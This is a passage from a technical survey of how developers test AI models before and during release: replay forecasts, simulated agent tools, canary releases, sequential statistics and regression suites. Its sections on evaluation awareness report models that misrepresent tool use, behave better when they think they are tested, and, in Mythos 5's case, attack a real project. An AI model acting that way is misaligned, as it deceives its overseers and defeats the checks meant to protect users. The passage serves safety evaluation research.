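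When the researchers later replayed conversations with GPT-5.1, their automatic search for new misbehaviour detected what they call "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had looked something up. This was the only significant new misbehaviour they knew of in the period, and it was fairly common, so its detection is weak evidence that the search would find something rarer.

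### Where the forecasts failed

A developer could also forecast by assuming that the next model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. Williams and colleagues had registered a prediction that their replay method would beat this assumption for GPT-5.4, but it didn't. The replay's forecast was better in 11 of the 20 categories, though its average score was slightly worse.

The score was based on how probable each forecast made the number of cases found later. If a forecast gives a rate of p, and the researchers later find K cases in N replies, the penalty is

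−[ K·log p + (N − K)·log(1 − p) ] / N

If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the replay would occur about 66% of the time (p = 0.657), so the test provides no evidence of an overall gain.

The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
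|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form. The direction of the error was also bad for a release gate. A developer comparing the forecast with GPT-5.2's actual rate would have expected calculator hacking to nearly disappear, but its rate tripled.

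The replay did do better than the no-change assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with three of the other nine. But nobody knows before release which categories will change. What a developer can see is which forecasts differ from the current rate. Eight of the GPT-5.4 forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's actual rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and five of these had the right direction. The three others, which are the last three rows of the table, all predicted a fall where the rate rose. (The researchers' own test of direction compares one simulation with another, which cancels errors common to both.)

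The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, registered new forecasts on 20 April, and only then looked at the outcomes. They later found mistakes in the analysis, including a wrongly copied rate that had favoured their method.

| Forecasts | p-value against "no change" | p-value against challenging prompts |
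|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with corrections made after seeing outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Only the forecasts of 6 March could have informed the decision to release GPT-5.4, and they didn't significantly beat either alternative. The forecasts for the two earlier models were entirely retrospective.

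### Separating old prompts from an unrealistic environment

A replay forecast can be wrong because users write different messages to the new model, or because the simulation differs from real use in some technical way. Williams and colleagues separated these causes with one additional measurement. Let

- F be the forecast, from GPT-5.4 answering GPT-5.2's old conversations,
- S be the rate when GPT-5.4 answers its own later conversations in the simulation, and
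- P be GPT-5.4's actual rate.

Then

F/P = (F/S) × (S/P)

F and S come from the same model and the same simulation, so F/S isolates the effect of the old prompts. S and P come from the same model and the same kind of conversation, so S/P isolates the effect of the environment. The two errors can partly cancel. If F is 30, S is 20 and P is 40, the old prompts raise the forecast by 50% and the environment halves it, so the forecast is only 25% too low.

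The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfectly realistic environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from what serves users, and they have since fixed this.

The finding is encouraging because engineers can make a simulation more realistic, but they can't know what users will write to an unreleased model. However, it comes from successive models in one series, and the researchers warn against applying it to a model with substantially new abilities.

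S is only available after release, but developers can have the incumbent answer its own recorded conversations at any time and compare the result with its actual record. If the two differ greatly, developers have reason to distrust the simulation before using it on a candidate.

### Simulating an agent's tools

A realistic test environment is hardest to create for agents, which may call tools hundreds of times in one session to read files, run programs or contact other services. Recreating the exact state of all those systems is often impossible, and letting an unreleased model act on the real ones could cause the damage the test is supposed to prevent.

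The researchers therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave that model the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a searchable collection of past tool calls and responses, and read-only access to network services.

A third model judged how realistic the simulated sessions were. It saw two continuations of the same session, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four. A rate of 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart.

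When GPT-5.4 answered its own recorded sessions in this environment, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones. This is the easiest case, because the original session is a good guide when the model takes steps similar to those on record. Williams and colleagues note that the session helps less when a new model does something very different. They also tuned the simulator's instructions over eight rounds against the model that judged it, so a different judge might find differences that this one missed.

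### A replay with public conversations

Outside evaluators can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors had received free access to older ChatGPT models in exchange for sharing their chats. With 100,000 of these conversations, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less.

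*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports results for five OpenAI models. For 95% of the forecasts, the error was at most a factor of about 11. With WildChat data, GPT-5.1 also showed its calculator hacking at about the real rate, although the older models in the original conversations did not have this habit. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents' work than for the others. This is unsurprising, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

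Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, a tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the WildChat and Petri rankings of these models were almost the same (a rank correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether ordinary chats give some evidence of how models behave when the stakes are high or Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults. The grader was an OpenAI model and may have favoured OpenAI's models, and repeating the comparison with another OpenAI model doesn't rule this out.

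### How often models recognise a test

All these methods assume that the candidate behaves the same way in testing as it will in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested, could undermine this assumption. Replays are less vulnerable to this problem because their prompts come from real users.

Williams and colleagues measured the advantage with GPT-5.2. They gave complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from real use or a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) was being tested, and for any reasoning about how people were overseeing or grading it.

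| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward gaming | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Tests of ability | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.1% |

The 5% for real use are all false alarms, many from users trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. The rate for replays is almost the same, so the replays contained few obvious signs of a test. The last row shows that the model could recognise a test without thinking about it. It identified nearly all the tests of ability when asked, but its reasoning during them never mentioned an alignment test.

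Invented tests can also be realistic if the tasks are ordinary. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) compared real coding sessions at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) with simulated sessions on the same kinds of task. When models were shown one of each and had to pick the simulated one, the best was right 62% of the time and most did worse than guessing. But all the models tested were better at telling simulated sessions from ordinary real ones when the simulated sessions included a chance to sabotage safety research.

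Souly and colleagues distinguish between suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment and suspicion caused by the task itself. If the same tasks occur in real use, they will arouse the same suspicion there, so the test is still representative. For tasks that models don't yet do in real use, some suspicion may be unavoidable. The low rate of suspicion in replays doesn't show that the rate is also low in dangerous situations, because a random sample of ordinary chats contains few of them, and the model may be more suspicious in those few than it is on average.

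Newer models more often consider whether they are in a test. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 36.3% of the scenarios when it reasoned in writing, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. AISI published newer results from its tests of unreleased models in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on 2 December 2026. In one of those tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). These percentages come from different tests, so they don't form a trend.

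A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six openly available models and found that all six represented tests and real use differently.

### Acting differently because of a test

Recognising a test does no harm to the measurement if the model behaves the same way regardless. Let r₁ be the rate of some misbehaviour when the model believes that it is in a test, and r₀ the rate when it doesn't. Let b_test and b_use be the shares of test sessions and real sessions in which it believes this. If nothing else differs, then

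rate in use − rate in test = (b_test − b_use) × (r₀ − r₁)

The error is zero if the belief doesn't change behaviour (r₀ = r₁) or is equally common in both settings (b_test = b_use). A good replay is designed to meet the second condition. The percentages in the previous table measure only how common recognition is, so they aren't enough to calculate how large the error would be.

One way to estimate r₀ − r₁ is to tell a model that it is in a test and leave everything else unchanged. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a task that offers a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57% of attempts without the notice and 53% with it. For its successor, Fable 5.2, the notice lowered the rate from 34% to 7%. With rates like these, a model that always recognised the test would take the shortcut in 7% of test attempts, but in about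 33% of real sessions if it suspected a test in 5% of them.

The experiment took only a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. A notice also differs from a suspicion the model forms by itself. Other research suggests the effect is often small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, in which reasoning models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are abilities that vary independently. A developer therefore can't infer the size of the effect from how often a model mentions tests, and has to measure it for each candidate.

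Companies' own safety reports don't always measure how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its results. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses the report on Mythos 5.2, for which investigators examined the model's internal activity during simulated conversations. In 43% of the transcripts, they linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema argues that the report gives little or no indication of whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the measured rates of misbehaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

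If a candidate recognizes that it is being tested, that casts more doubt on a pass than on a failure. After Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during an AISI security test in July 2026, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues repeated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for this. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation isn't real. Under this recommendation, a release gate would block a candidate that misbehaves in a replay, even if it thought it was being tested.

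## Releasing the candidate to a small share of users

Unlike a replay or shadow run, a canary release shows how users react to the candidate. The developers give it to a small share of users, compare those users with others who still have the incumbent, and withdraw it if something gets worse. Otherwise they raise the share in steps until everyone has it. (Miners once took canaries underground because the birds succumbed to poisonous gas before people did.)

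An A/B test also divides users between two versions, but developers run it to find out whether the new version is better and by how much, whereas they run a canary to find out whether to stop the release.

| | Canary release | A/B test |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the candidate doing harm? | Does the candidate bring a benefit? |
| Share of users who get the candidate | Small at first | Often half of those in the test |
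| Usual length | Minutes to days | Often two weeks |
| If the evidence is unclear | The release usually continues | The incumbent usually stays |

### Random assignment

If the company randomly assigns users to the candidate or the current model and compares their ratings over the same days, the two groups' ratings differ only because of the model or by chance. If it gave the candidate to its own staff or to volunteers, a difference in ratings could come from the people instead of the model. Comparing this week's ratings with last week's is also unreliable, because users' questions change with the news and the school calendar.

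The result still describes only the days of the test. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that canary releases of models under changing conditions have received little formal study. A retrained candidate may also have learned from a temporary disturbance that continues during its test.

Developers usually assign whole users or devices, not single conversations, so that nobody switches between models in the middle of a task. But one person's conversations tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number from different people. For tests at Meta, Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026), in *Let Them Peek*, replace the number of days t with an effective number:

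n_eff(t) = t² / Σᵢⱼ Rᵢⱼ

where Rᵢⱼ is the correlation between the results of days i and j. If every pair of days has a correlation of 0.1, a 14-day test is worth about six independent days. Ignoring this makes the results look more certain than they are.

### No evidence of harm, or evidence of no serious harm

A guardrail metric measures something that the developers don't expect to improve but don't want to damage, such as response time, complaints or the share of users who come back. Schultzberg, in *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics*, describes two ways in which teams at Spotify test such metrics:

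- In an inferiority test, they look for evidence that the new version is worse, and release it if they find none.
- In a non-inferiority test, they choose a margin in advance, and release the new version only if there is evidence that it isn't worse by more than that margin.

Suppose 1,000 users in each group rate one reply, and the thumbs-up rate is 54% for the incumbent and 52% for the candidate. The difference is −2 points, with one-sided 95% limits of −5.7 and +1.7. The candidate passes an inferiority test because the upper limit is above zero, but it fails a non-inferiority test with a 1-point margin because the loss could be as large as 5.7 points.

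With 200,000 ratings in each group and a difference of −0.5 points, the limits are about −0.8 and −0.2. The candidate fails the inferiority test because it is clearly worse, but passes the non-inferiority test because the loss is smaller than the developers said they would tolerate.

An inferiority test is easy to pass with little data. With 1,000 ratings per group, a candidate that is truly 2 points worse has a 77% chance of passing. In a non-inferiority test with a margin of 1 point, a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent needs about 31,000 ratings per group for an 80% chance of passing. Schultzberg still recommends that inexperienced teams start with inferiority tests, because choosing a margin is difficult and a weak guardrail is better than none. Almost all teams at Spotify switch to non-inferiority tests within a year. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* (2025) describes the company's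 reporting framework, in which a neutral result counts as informative only if the test was strong.

Most releases have several guardrails and, as with multiple safety conditions, the main drawback is more false blocks. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) therefore raises the power of each guardrail test and corrects the false-positive rate only for the number of metrics that developers hope to improve. With five guardrails, 96% power for each test keeps the total risk of a false block at or below 20%, but requires almost twice as much data as a single guardrail test with 80% power.

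Guardrail metrics often change the release decision. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* (2026) reports that teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments because a secondary metric such as session length, crash rate or retention got worse. Offline evaluation had flagged none of these problems. The experiments cover product changes in general, not just new models, and some rollbacks may have been false alarms. If a team runs inferiority tests on ten independent metrics at the 5% level, 40% of harmless changes will appear to damage at least one.

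### Rare harms

Suppose the assistant has a million conversations a day and the company produces a new candidate every five hours, as Cursor can. A canary with 5% of the traffic then covers about 10,000 conversations before the next candidate arrives. If a certain harm occurs in none of them, the highest rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/10,000

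After full release, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 300 cases a day.

Comparing two low rates takes far more data. To detect an increase from p₁ to p₂ with a 5% one-sided error rate and 80% power, each group needs about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

conversations. For a doubling from 1 to 2 per 100,000, this is about 1.9 million, enough for roughly 19 cases in one group and 37 in the other. A 5% canary would need 37 days to collect them. Using all the remaining traffic as the comparison group would shorten this to about 25 days, which is still much too long for a company that retrains every night. By contrast, the canary could detect a fall in the thumbs-up rate from 54% to 53% in less than a day.

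How much data is enough also depends on the cost of a mistake. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers tests in which people try to provoke failures and find none. The clean result has to multiply the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor no larger than

τ = 1 / (L · O₀)

where O₀ is the odds before the test and L is the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay. With even odds and L = 100, the testers need about 9,200 clean trials for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and about 92,000 for 1 in 10,000.

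The canary is too small to reliably detect the rarest harms. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations has a 1% chance of appearing among 10,000, but would occur about once a day after full release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) therefore proposes giving each query a continuous risk score instead of waiting for failures. This measured risk grows predictably with the number of queries, so developers can extrapolate from a small test to full use.

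### Checking a test while it runs

Developers check the canary's results repeatedly because they want to withdraw a harmful candidate quickly. With an ordinary statistical test, this raises the risk of false alarms, because a 5% error rate applies to a single planned check. The measured difference between two identical groups drifts up and down by chance, and every additional check is another opportunity to catch it at an extreme. The risk of at least one false alarm is about 14% with five evenly spaced checks and about 19% with ten.

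In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) simulated 100 canary releases in which the two versions were identical. They tested after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two ordinary tests at the 5% level gave false alarms in 64 and 57 of the canaries. A sequential test, designed for repeated checking, gave none.

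In a canary, such errors are false blocks. They are false passes if the developers repeatedly check for an improvement and release the candidate at the first significant result.

An always-valid test limits the risk of a false alarm over the whole run, however often anyone looks. One way to construct such a test is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the candidate is worse than the incumbent, whose value is 0.54. Each rating r (1 for a thumbs-up, 0 otherwise) multiplies the gambler's money by

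1 − 0.5 × (r − 0.54)

A thumbs-up multiplies the gambler's money by 0.77, and a reply without one multiplies it by 1.27. If the candidate's value is also 0.54, the average factor is 0.54 × 0.77 + 0.46 × 1.27 = 1, so the gambler breaks even on average. If the candidate is better, the gambler loses money on average.

Nobody who starts a fair game with $1 can have more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, because stopping at $20 would then make an average profit. This result is called Ville's inequality. The developers can therefore update the gambler's money after every rating and stop the canary if it reaches $20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the candidate's true value is only 0.44, this typically takes about 160 ratings. (In practice, they would compare the candidate with a control group, since they don't know the incumbent's value exactly.)

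### Netflix's canary tests

Lindon and colleagues developed their sequential test for new versions of the Netflix app. One important measurement is the delay between pressing play and the start of the film. A few very long delays do more damage than many tiny ones, and an average could hide them, so Lindon and colleagues compare the whole distribution.

Let F(x) be the share of plays that start within x milliseconds, and

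D(x) = F_incumbent(x) − F_candidate(x)

A positive D(x) means that fewer of the candidate's plays start in time. The method calculates a confidence band for D that holds for all x and at all times simultaneously. The canary ends in one of two ways:

- If the band lies entirely above zero for any x, the candidate is slower, and the developers receive an alert.
- If the band lies below a tolerance τ for every x, any slowdown is too small to matter, and the candidate passes.

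The tolerance ensures that the canary ends, since a test of two identical versions could otherwise run forever. With a 1% error rate and τ = 0.05, the formula Netflix uses implies a maximum of about 58,000 observations per group.

In one real canary, the test detected longer delays after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped films from playing on several devices, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. The older method would have taken 30 minutes or more. Both are selected cases involving frequent events that the app reports at once, whereas a wrong answer to a medical question triggers no such report. Lindon and colleagues say that tests on rarely used devices take longer.

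Developers can also speed up a canary by adjusting for device differences unrelated to the new version. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) found that this adjustment clearly shortened a canary at a streaming company.

### Continuous monitoring from the incumbent's traffic

The same betting argument works for off-policy evaluation. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, replace the reward r with the weighted reward w·r, whose average under the logging policy equals the candidate's value. For every possible value ν, an imaginary gambler bets that the true value is higher, and each record multiplies the stake by

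1 + λ(w·r − ν)

The developers may choose a new λ before each record, within limits that keep the stake from becoming negative. The lower confidence bound is the smallest ν for which the gambler has made less than $20. Unlike an ordinary bound, it remains valid when developers recompute it after every conversation, so they can release the candidate as soon as they are confident that it beats the incumbent. This procedure is called gated deployment.

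The logging policy may change during the test, even in response to the data, as long as the developers know its probabilities. The method requires overlap but not a known maximum weight. It also assumes that users' later questions and reactions don't depend on the replies they received earlier. That assumption may be reasonable for single recommendations but not for long conversations.

If the candidate's value changes over time, Waudby-Smith and colleagues offer a version that covers the average value so far. That average can be misleading after a recent drop. If the value is 0.66 for 1,000 conversations and then 0.40 for the next 200, the average is still 0.62.

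### Practice in 2026

For applications built on language models, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends giving a change to 5–10% of traffic, watching errors, delays and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours, and rolling back if they get worse. In the example with a million daily conversations, two days at 5% provide 100,000 conversations, which is plenty to detect a fall in average ratings. But a harm that occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations would be expected to appear only once.

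Meta's standard A/B test lasts 14 days. Always-valid tests suit this poorly because they also guard against errors after the deadline, when nobody will look at the results. Perini and colleagues instead calculate the probability each day that the final result will pass the usual significance test. They launch the new version early if that probability is very high and abandon the version if it is very low. On about 2,000 past experiments, this shortened the average test by 43%, to eight days, while meeting a target of at most 10% false positives.

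The error rate holds only if people follow the stopping rule. Perini and colleagues note that experimenters often wait after a signal to stop, for example until the guardrail metrics settle. If they ignore a signal to abandon the change and keep collecting data, a useless change has more chances to pass. Perini and colleagues recommend that software enforce the decision, with exceptions only for data-quality checks specified in advance.

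*Always-On Experimentation* (Sandoval, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets developers add candidates to a running experiment and remove them at any time, provided they base these decisions only on past data. The company assigns users at random again whenever the set of candidates changes. The method suits a system that produces a stream of updates, though the researchers' test is only partly based on real data.

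### Three faults at Anthropic

In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described how faults in the systems that run its Claude models had made their answers worse for several weeks. The models' weights had not changed, so a gate that tested only new weights would have missed the faults.

The first fault began on 5 August, when the system sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed traffic made the fault much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

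The other two faults began in late August. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. In the other, a compiler error sometimes removed the most likely next word from consideration.

Anthropic normally uses benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and small canary groups before a wider release, but it doesn't say whether each of these changes went through a canary. Its evaluations didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The symptoms also differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

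A fault that affects few requests is hard to detect. If a fault lowers the thumbs-up rate by 20 points on 0.8% of requests, the overall rate falls by 0.16 points, and a test with 80% power needs about 1.2 million ratings per group. If the same fault affects 16% of requests, the overall rate falls by 3.2 points, and 3,000 ratings per group are enough. A canary on 5 August could easily have missed the fault, and would probably have ended long before the traffic change made it worse.

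The average also didn't show that some users were affected more than others. After one request went to the wrong server, the same user's later requests were likely to go there too, so counting users with repeated failures might have revealed the fault sooner than the average rating. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

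Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar failure in 2026, when three changes to the product, again not to the weights, reduced the quality of Claude Code. One bug affected only sessions idle for over an hour, and it got past code reviews, automated tests and internal use. An instruction to write more briefly had shown no problem in several weeks of internal testing, but broader evaluations later revealed a 3% drop. For changes that might make the model less capable, Anthropic promised gradual releases and "soak periods", in which a change runs for some time before reaching more users.

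### Slow harms

A canary release can detect only harms that appear while it is running. Users of Cursor's Composer typically react within an hour of a suggested edit. In an A/B test, Jackson and colleagues found that an updated model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These results give little evidence of whether the code will be hard to maintain a year later. A harmful change can even improve users' quick reactions, as when a version of GPT-4o that turned out to flatter its users did better in an A/B test.

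One remedy is a holdback, a group of users who receive no updates for a long period. Spotify's *Search journey towards better experimentation practices* describes holding some users back from all changes for a quarter, then running one experiment on them to measure the combined effect. If each of 90 nightly updates lowered the thumbs-up rate by 0.05 percentage points, detecting one such loss would take about 12 million ratings per group, but detecting the total loss of 4.5 points would take about 1,500.

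The result comes after most users have suffered the loss, and it doesn't show which updates caused it. Users in the holdback also miss any improvements, and the company has to keep an old model running for them.

### Effects that spread between users

The comparison between groups assumes that giving the candidate to one user doesn't affect another. A coding assistant can easily break this assumption, because colleagues work on the same code. Suppose the candidate changes a user's satisfaction by

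a·z + b·s

where z is 1 if that user has the candidate and 0 if not, and s is the share of all users who have it. Both groups experience b·s, so the measured difference is a, but the effect of a full release is a + b. If the candidate saves its own user no time but leaves errors for colleagues to repair, a is zero and b is negative. The canary then shows no difference, however many users it includes.

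Spillovers can also exaggerate a difference. If the candidate's users take computing capacity from everyone else, the control group gets slower answers, which makes the candidate look better than it is.

Developers can reduce these errors by assigning whole teams or companies to one version. This requires more data, because people in the same team tend to have similar experiences. With ten people per team and a correlation of 0.1 between teammates, the test needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many users. Assigning users by team also doesn't help when effects spread beyond the team, for example through published code. The always-on method of Sandoval and colleagues also assumes that users' outcomes are independent.

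### The objection that a canary tests on people

Users in a canary release bear the risk of an untested model, often without knowing it. The usual defence is that a canary exposes fewer people than an immediate full release, which is a good reason to prefer it but doesn't justify releasing a doubtful candidate at all. Asking for volunteers would respect people's choice, but volunteers may differ from other users, so the result might not apply to everyone.

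Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, propose a stricter condition for search and recommendation systems. They release a learned policy only when the lower confidence bound on its value, estimated from logged data, is at least as high as the upper bound for the policy in use. This spares users many bad choices during learning. They prove that the risk is limited at any one time, but not over a series of checks.

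When a harm is rare and severe, an unacceptable number of people may suffer it before the result is statistically convincing. In the example of a harm that doubles from 1 to 2 per 100,000 conversations, about 37 people in the candidate's group would suffer it before the test was likely to detect the increase. The developers could instead stop the release after one confirmed case. But if the incumbent causes the same harm once in 100,000 conversations and the canary has 50,000 conversations a day, this rule would stop an equally safe candidate on its first day 39% of the time.

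## Regression suites that block an update

With a regression suite, developers can test a candidate policy on dangerous questions as often as they like before releasing it to any user, whereas a canary release reveals a rare harm only after it has happened to somebody. The term "regression" comes from software engineering, where it means a deterioration after an update.

### What a suite contains

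Each case consists of an input and whatever the candidate needs in order to respond, such as an earlier conversation or a program to repair. A grader decides whether the response is acceptable. The grader can be an answer key, a program that runs the candidate's code, a person, or another language model with written instructions. A threshold then turns the grades into a decision. A suite for the chat assistant might look like this:

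| Cases | Number | Grader | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 3,100 | Answer key | Block if accuracy is significantly lower than the incumbent's |
| Questions in Spanish | 340 | Answer key | The same rule, applied to this group alone |
| Requests for dangerous medical advice | 200 | Language model, then a doctor | Block after any confirmed failure |
| Unsolved research problems | 150 | Expert | Record the score, never block |

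The Spanish questions are included to detect regressions in a subgroup. If 5% of everyday questions were in Spanish and accuracy on those fell from 90% to 80%, overall accuracy would fall by only half a percentage point.

The research problems only track progress, so they should be hard enough to leave room for improvement. A blocking test needs tasks that the incumbent already does reliably, because a candidate can't regress on a task the incumbent fails. If the incumbent solves 30% of a set of problems, only those 30% can reveal a regression. Developers can move a problem into the blocking part of the suite once the incumbent solves it consistently.

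No suite can block a harm for which nobody wrote a case, such as the flattery in the GPT-4o update.

### Damage behind a better average

Suppose the incumbent answers 900 of 1,000 cases correctly and the candidate 910. The results might break down as follows:

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent right | 870 | 30 |
| Incumbent wrong | 40 | 60 |

The 30 cases that the incumbent got right and the candidate gets wrong are negative flips. They make up 3% of all cases and one in 30 of the cases the incumbent got right. If failures are independent, someone who relies on the assistant for 20 tasks it does well has about a 49% chance that the update will break at least one of them.

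The change in accuracy is the rate of positive flips (wrong answers that become right) minus the rate of negative flips (right answers that become wrong). A gate that compares only average accuracy therefore treats a candidate that fixes 4% of answers and breaks 3% the same as one that fixes 1% and breaks none.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measured negative flips in image classifiers, which are images the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. They compared two copies of the same network whose training differed only in the random starting values. Both classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, but on 10.4% of the images one was right and the other wrong, so replacing either with the other would introduce new errors on about 5%. Even replacing a very old network with a far more accurate one introduced new errors on 3%. This happens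 because training reduces the average error, and many different sets of mistakes have the same average.

The same study also tested ways to prevent negative flips during training. Giving more weight to examples that the old model got right barely helped on one dataset and made things worse on another. A better method, focal distillation, trains the new model to imitate the old one's outputs, especially where the old one was right. It reduced negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35% of cases, with almost no change in the error rate. Averaging the outputs of many networks reduced them to 1.70%, but required about 15 times as many parameters.

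A limit on negative flips can't be the only rule in a gate, because an exact copy of the old classifier has no negative flips and would pass without improving anything.

### Negative flips in language models

In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) found the same problem when developers replace the language model that an application uses. They fine-tuned the old and new models the same way for each task, then compared the models' answers.

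| Update | Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Negative flips, share of all cases | Share of right answers that broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | Choosing how a text continues | 72.7% | 72.9% | 10.3% | 14% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | Choosing how a text continues | 69.8% | 78.0% | 3.1% | 4% |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | School mathematics | 24.5% | 33.1% | 8.5% | 35% |
| Vicuna 1.3 to Vicuna 1.5 | School mathematics | 26.7% | 29.9% | 11.6% | 43% |

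Updates that brought little improvement tended to have the most negative flips. That is a bad sign for nightly retraining, where most updates are small. A nightly update would probably change fewer answers, though, because it starts from the incumbent's weights, whereas the models compared here were trained separately. These models were also tiny by current standards, so a developer would have to measure the rate of negative flips on their own system.

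Regressions are harder to define for free text. Echterhoff and colleagues scored summaries of dialogues by how many words they shared with a reference summary. When Llama 2 replaced Llama 1, the average score rose slightly, from 32.1 to 32.3, but 49% of the summaries scored lower than before. A rule that no case may score lower would therefore block almost any update. The researchers also report the average size of the losses, so developers can ignore trivial ones. For multiple-choice questions, they also count changes from one wrong answer to another, since users may have learned to work around a familiar mistake.

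Their remedy is a small add-on to the new model. During training, the add-on imitates the new model where the add-on's own prediction is right and the old model where that prediction is wrong. In the first row of the table, this cut negative flips from 10.3% to 6.1%. It also raised accuracy to 79.5%, which accounts for some of the reduction. But negative flips increased slightly for the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2. The researchers warn that imitating an old model may also pass on its biases.

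*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea to inputs that someone has altered to fool a model, because an updated model can still answer the original input correctly but lose the old model's resistance to altered versions. A chat assistant's suite should therefore include several rewordings of each dangerous request. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) continues the work on preventing flips, but for current language models the clearest public evidence of regressions comes from two cases in 2026, at Anthropic and OpenAI.

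### How many cases a suite needs

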